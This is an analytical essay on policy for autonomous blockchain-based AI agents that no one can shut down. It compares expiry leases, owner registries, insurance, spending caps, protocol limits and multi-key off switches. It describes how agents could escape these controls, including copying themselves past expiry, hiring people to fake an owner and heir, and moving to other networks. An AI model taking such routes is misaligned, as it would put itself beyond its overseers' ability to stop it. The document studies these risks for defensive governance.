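An owner who still wanted the agent could renew it before it expired. If the renewal period were 90 days and the owner died at a random point in it, the agent would run for another 45 days on average and 90 at most. Expiry would stop a forgotten agent without anyone having to find it. Copies would have to inherit the original expiry date, or an agent could keep running past that date by copying itself.

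The limit has to be somewhere the launcher and the agent cannot remove it. If it is only a line in an open-source harness, it is easy to delete. Instead, a host could end the lease unless a person renewed it, or a smart contract could release only enough money for the next 90 days. A launcher could still write a script that renewed the agent automatically, so the host or contract would need some proof that a living person had made the decision to renew.

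Hu and Fangting explore the consequences of that requirement by inventing an Ethereum standard, dated 2035, under which every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it in time, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property.

Rules that take effect when an agent's owner dies could be abused. Thieves could bribe officials to declare a living owner dead, then take the agent. Other people could suppress the record of a real death and keep collecting the profits. An heir who would automatically inherit a valuable agent might have a motive to murder the owner. Requiring several independent witnesses, and a delay in which the supposedly dead owner can object, would make false declarations harder, but each safeguard needs another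 trusted institution.

In the final attack, the agent hires people to pass identity checks and creates a fictitious owner and heir. The register then lists the agent as complying with every rule, although the agent controls its own inheritance. This case is hypothetical, but a human launcher could hire a false owner today. Any rule that requires a human has this weakness if the check confirms only that a human exists.

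### What the IC3 review says about unstoppable agents

The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at several universities, published Allen and colleagues' survey in June 2026 and revised it in August. Allen and colleagues use the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, whether someone released them deliberately or they escaped. They write that the necessary abilities are emerging but name no existing agent that qualifies.

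The survey lists as an open research question how to detect and shut down agents where "no single party has the authority or ability to intervene". It does not offer a method of stopping them.

It does suggest limiting how much agents that use blockchain services can spend and how many transactions they can make, before any harm occurs. A *circuit breaker* would automatically suspend an agent's permissions if it began spending unusually fast or departed from its declared behaviour, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a graduated version for a controlled market of agents. The first response might be to raise fees or slow down one group of agents, and the last would be to pause all non-essential activity until someone had analysed the problem.

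A cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped the agent Lobstar Wilde from sending tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. It would not have helped the manufacturer, because publishing a false report costs almost nothing and involves no unusual payment. These limits also work only on money that the agent cannot move any other way, so a launcher could avoid them by giving the agent an ordinary wallet.

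### From rules for people to limits in protocols

Hu and Rong want to build such limits into the protocols that agents depend on, so that the limits work without anyone having to obey them. They draw on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between *regulative* rules, which tell people how to carry on an existing activity, and *constitutive* rules, which define the activity. A speed limit is regulative because a driver can break it, whereas the rules of chess are constitutive because moving a rook diagonally isn't a move in chess.

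A second draft standard, ERC-8183, puts a customer's payment for an agent's job into a smart contract, which releases the money only after an evaluator confirms the result. An extra rule could block the job if the agent's reputation were too low. Hu and Rong present the standard as a response to the incapacitation gap, but it only withholds payment. An agent with savings, or with customers who pay it directly, would keep running.

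Hu and Rong accept that whoever writes such rules gains a lot of power, and they set four conditions for using it:

- *Legitimacy*: the people who set the rules need proper authority to do so. A vote of token holders may not provide it, because the wealthy have more votes and many people affected have none.
- *Contestability*: people must be able to challenge and change the rules, for example through an upgrade procedure or an expiry date.
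- *Transparency*: people must be able to read what the rules do and what trade-offs they involve. Publishing the code is not enough.
- *Non-domination*: nobody may use control of the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

The second condition conflicts with the promise of limits that nobody can evade, because a majority with the power to correct bad rules could also use it to repeal a rule that restrains dangerous agents it profits from.

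Someone also has to persuade or compel developers to write the limits, and validators to run them. Hu and Rong concede this. They expect authority to shift to the people and companies behind the infrastructure, such as TEE manufacturers and the developers who maintain blockchain software, who they say can still be given rules. But the reason for turning to protocols was that there was no one to give rules to. If governments can regulate TEE manufacturers, they can also regulate hosts and stablecoin issuers, who can interrupt one agent without changing the rules for everybody.

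The infrastructure's builders may not want to cooperate, because some of their customers are paying for systems that no human can override, as interviews by Hu, Liu and Rong showed. If one blockchain adopted strict limits, agents could move to another, and validators who disagreed could keep running the old version, as a minority did after The DAO hack. Hu and Rong still think it is easier to coordinate a few known builders than to find the countless people who launch agents anonymously. That is plausible for TEEs, because few companies make the chips, but much less plausible for blockchains, because anyone can copy the software and start a new one.

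### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who must adopt it | Accountability gap | Incapacitation gap | How an unwilling launcher escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for instances | AI companies and online services | Narrows it if the ID leads to a person | Leaves it open | Runs an open-weight model without an ID |
| Registered human owner | Legislators, and everyone who deals with agents | Closes it if the owner is real | Closes it only if the owner must keep an off switch | Pays a false owner or finds suppliers that don't check |
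| Know Your Agent | Financial companies | Closes it for agents whose owners they verify | Narrows it, since they can freeze accounts | Uses a self-custodial wallet |
| ERC-8004 registry | Agents and their customers | Narrows it only if the entry names a person | Leaves it open | Stays out or starts again with a new wallet |
| Checks on compute buyers | Cloud companies and other hosts | Narrows it | Narrows it, since the host can find the machine | Uses a permissionless network or a home computer |
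| Deposit | Hosts or registries | Leaves it open but pays some compensation | Leaves it open | Finds a host that asks for none |
| Compulsory insurance | Legislators, insurers and hosts | Closes it if insurers verify owners | Narrows it if insurers require an off switch | Goes uninsured |
| Expiry and renewal | Hosts, or developers of contracts that hold agents' money | Leaves it open | Closes it for forgotten agents | Removes the limit or automates renewal |
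| Spending caps and circuit breakers | Developers of wallets and contracts | Leaves it open | Narrows it by limiting spending | Uses an ordinary wallet |
| Limits in protocols | Developers, validators and TEE manufacturers | Depends on the rule | Narrows it for agents that need the protocol | Moves to another network |

These measures would be harder to avoid in combination than individually. Suppose hosts accepted only insured agents with a verified owner and a 90-day lease. If an honest launcher died, the agent would stop when its lease expired, and the insurer could pay claims. A dishonest launcher could still avoid the requirements by finding one host that didn't enforce them.

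### The case for software that nobody can stop

A government could use the same measures to silence people. Suppose the newsletter agent had truthfully reported that a minister took bribes. The minister could use the register to find out whom to arrest, and order the hosts to remove the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that reduced anonymity can endanger people's safety, deter whistleblowers and discourage new ideas, so identity binding may not suit every use.

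Resistance to interference has other lawful uses. Allen and colleagues value blockchain payments partly because blockchains can treat all transactions alike when someone might want to suppress some. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said in 2022 that he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine. A developer who cannot take over an agent cannot steal its depositors' money or be forced by a criminal to hand over a key.

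These reasons are strongest for software that stores information or follows fixed rules. A whistleblower needs a document to stay online, and copies on many computers can keep it there without a program that spends money and publishes new claims for years. A deposit could let someone launch an agent anonymously while setting money aside for victims, though a poor dissident might not be able to afford it.

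Dividing the off switch among several people would make it harder to abuse. Suppose five people in different countries each have a key, and any three of them together can stop the agent. If each is available and willing to act in a real emergency with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are is:

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

With $p = 0.8$, the agent can be stopped in about 94 per cent of emergencies, compared with 80 per cent for a single keyholder. The same formula gives the risk of abuse. If a government has a 10 per cent chance of coercing each keyholder, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of coercing three. The arrangement also keeps working after the owner dies. It works less well if all five keyholders live in one country or work for one company, because one government or employer could then pressure them all.

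Opposition to agents without human control also comes from within the blockchain community. When Sigil Wen announced Conway's automaton in February 2026, Buterin objected that putting more distance between humans and AI was bad for the world. He argued that doing so produced little of value today and would increase the risk of an irreversible disaster as AI became more powerful. He also complained that the automaton relied on OpenAI and Anthropic. Wen could address that by switching to an open-weight model on decentralised machines, but this would remove two of the companies able to interrupt an automaton and put it even further from human control.
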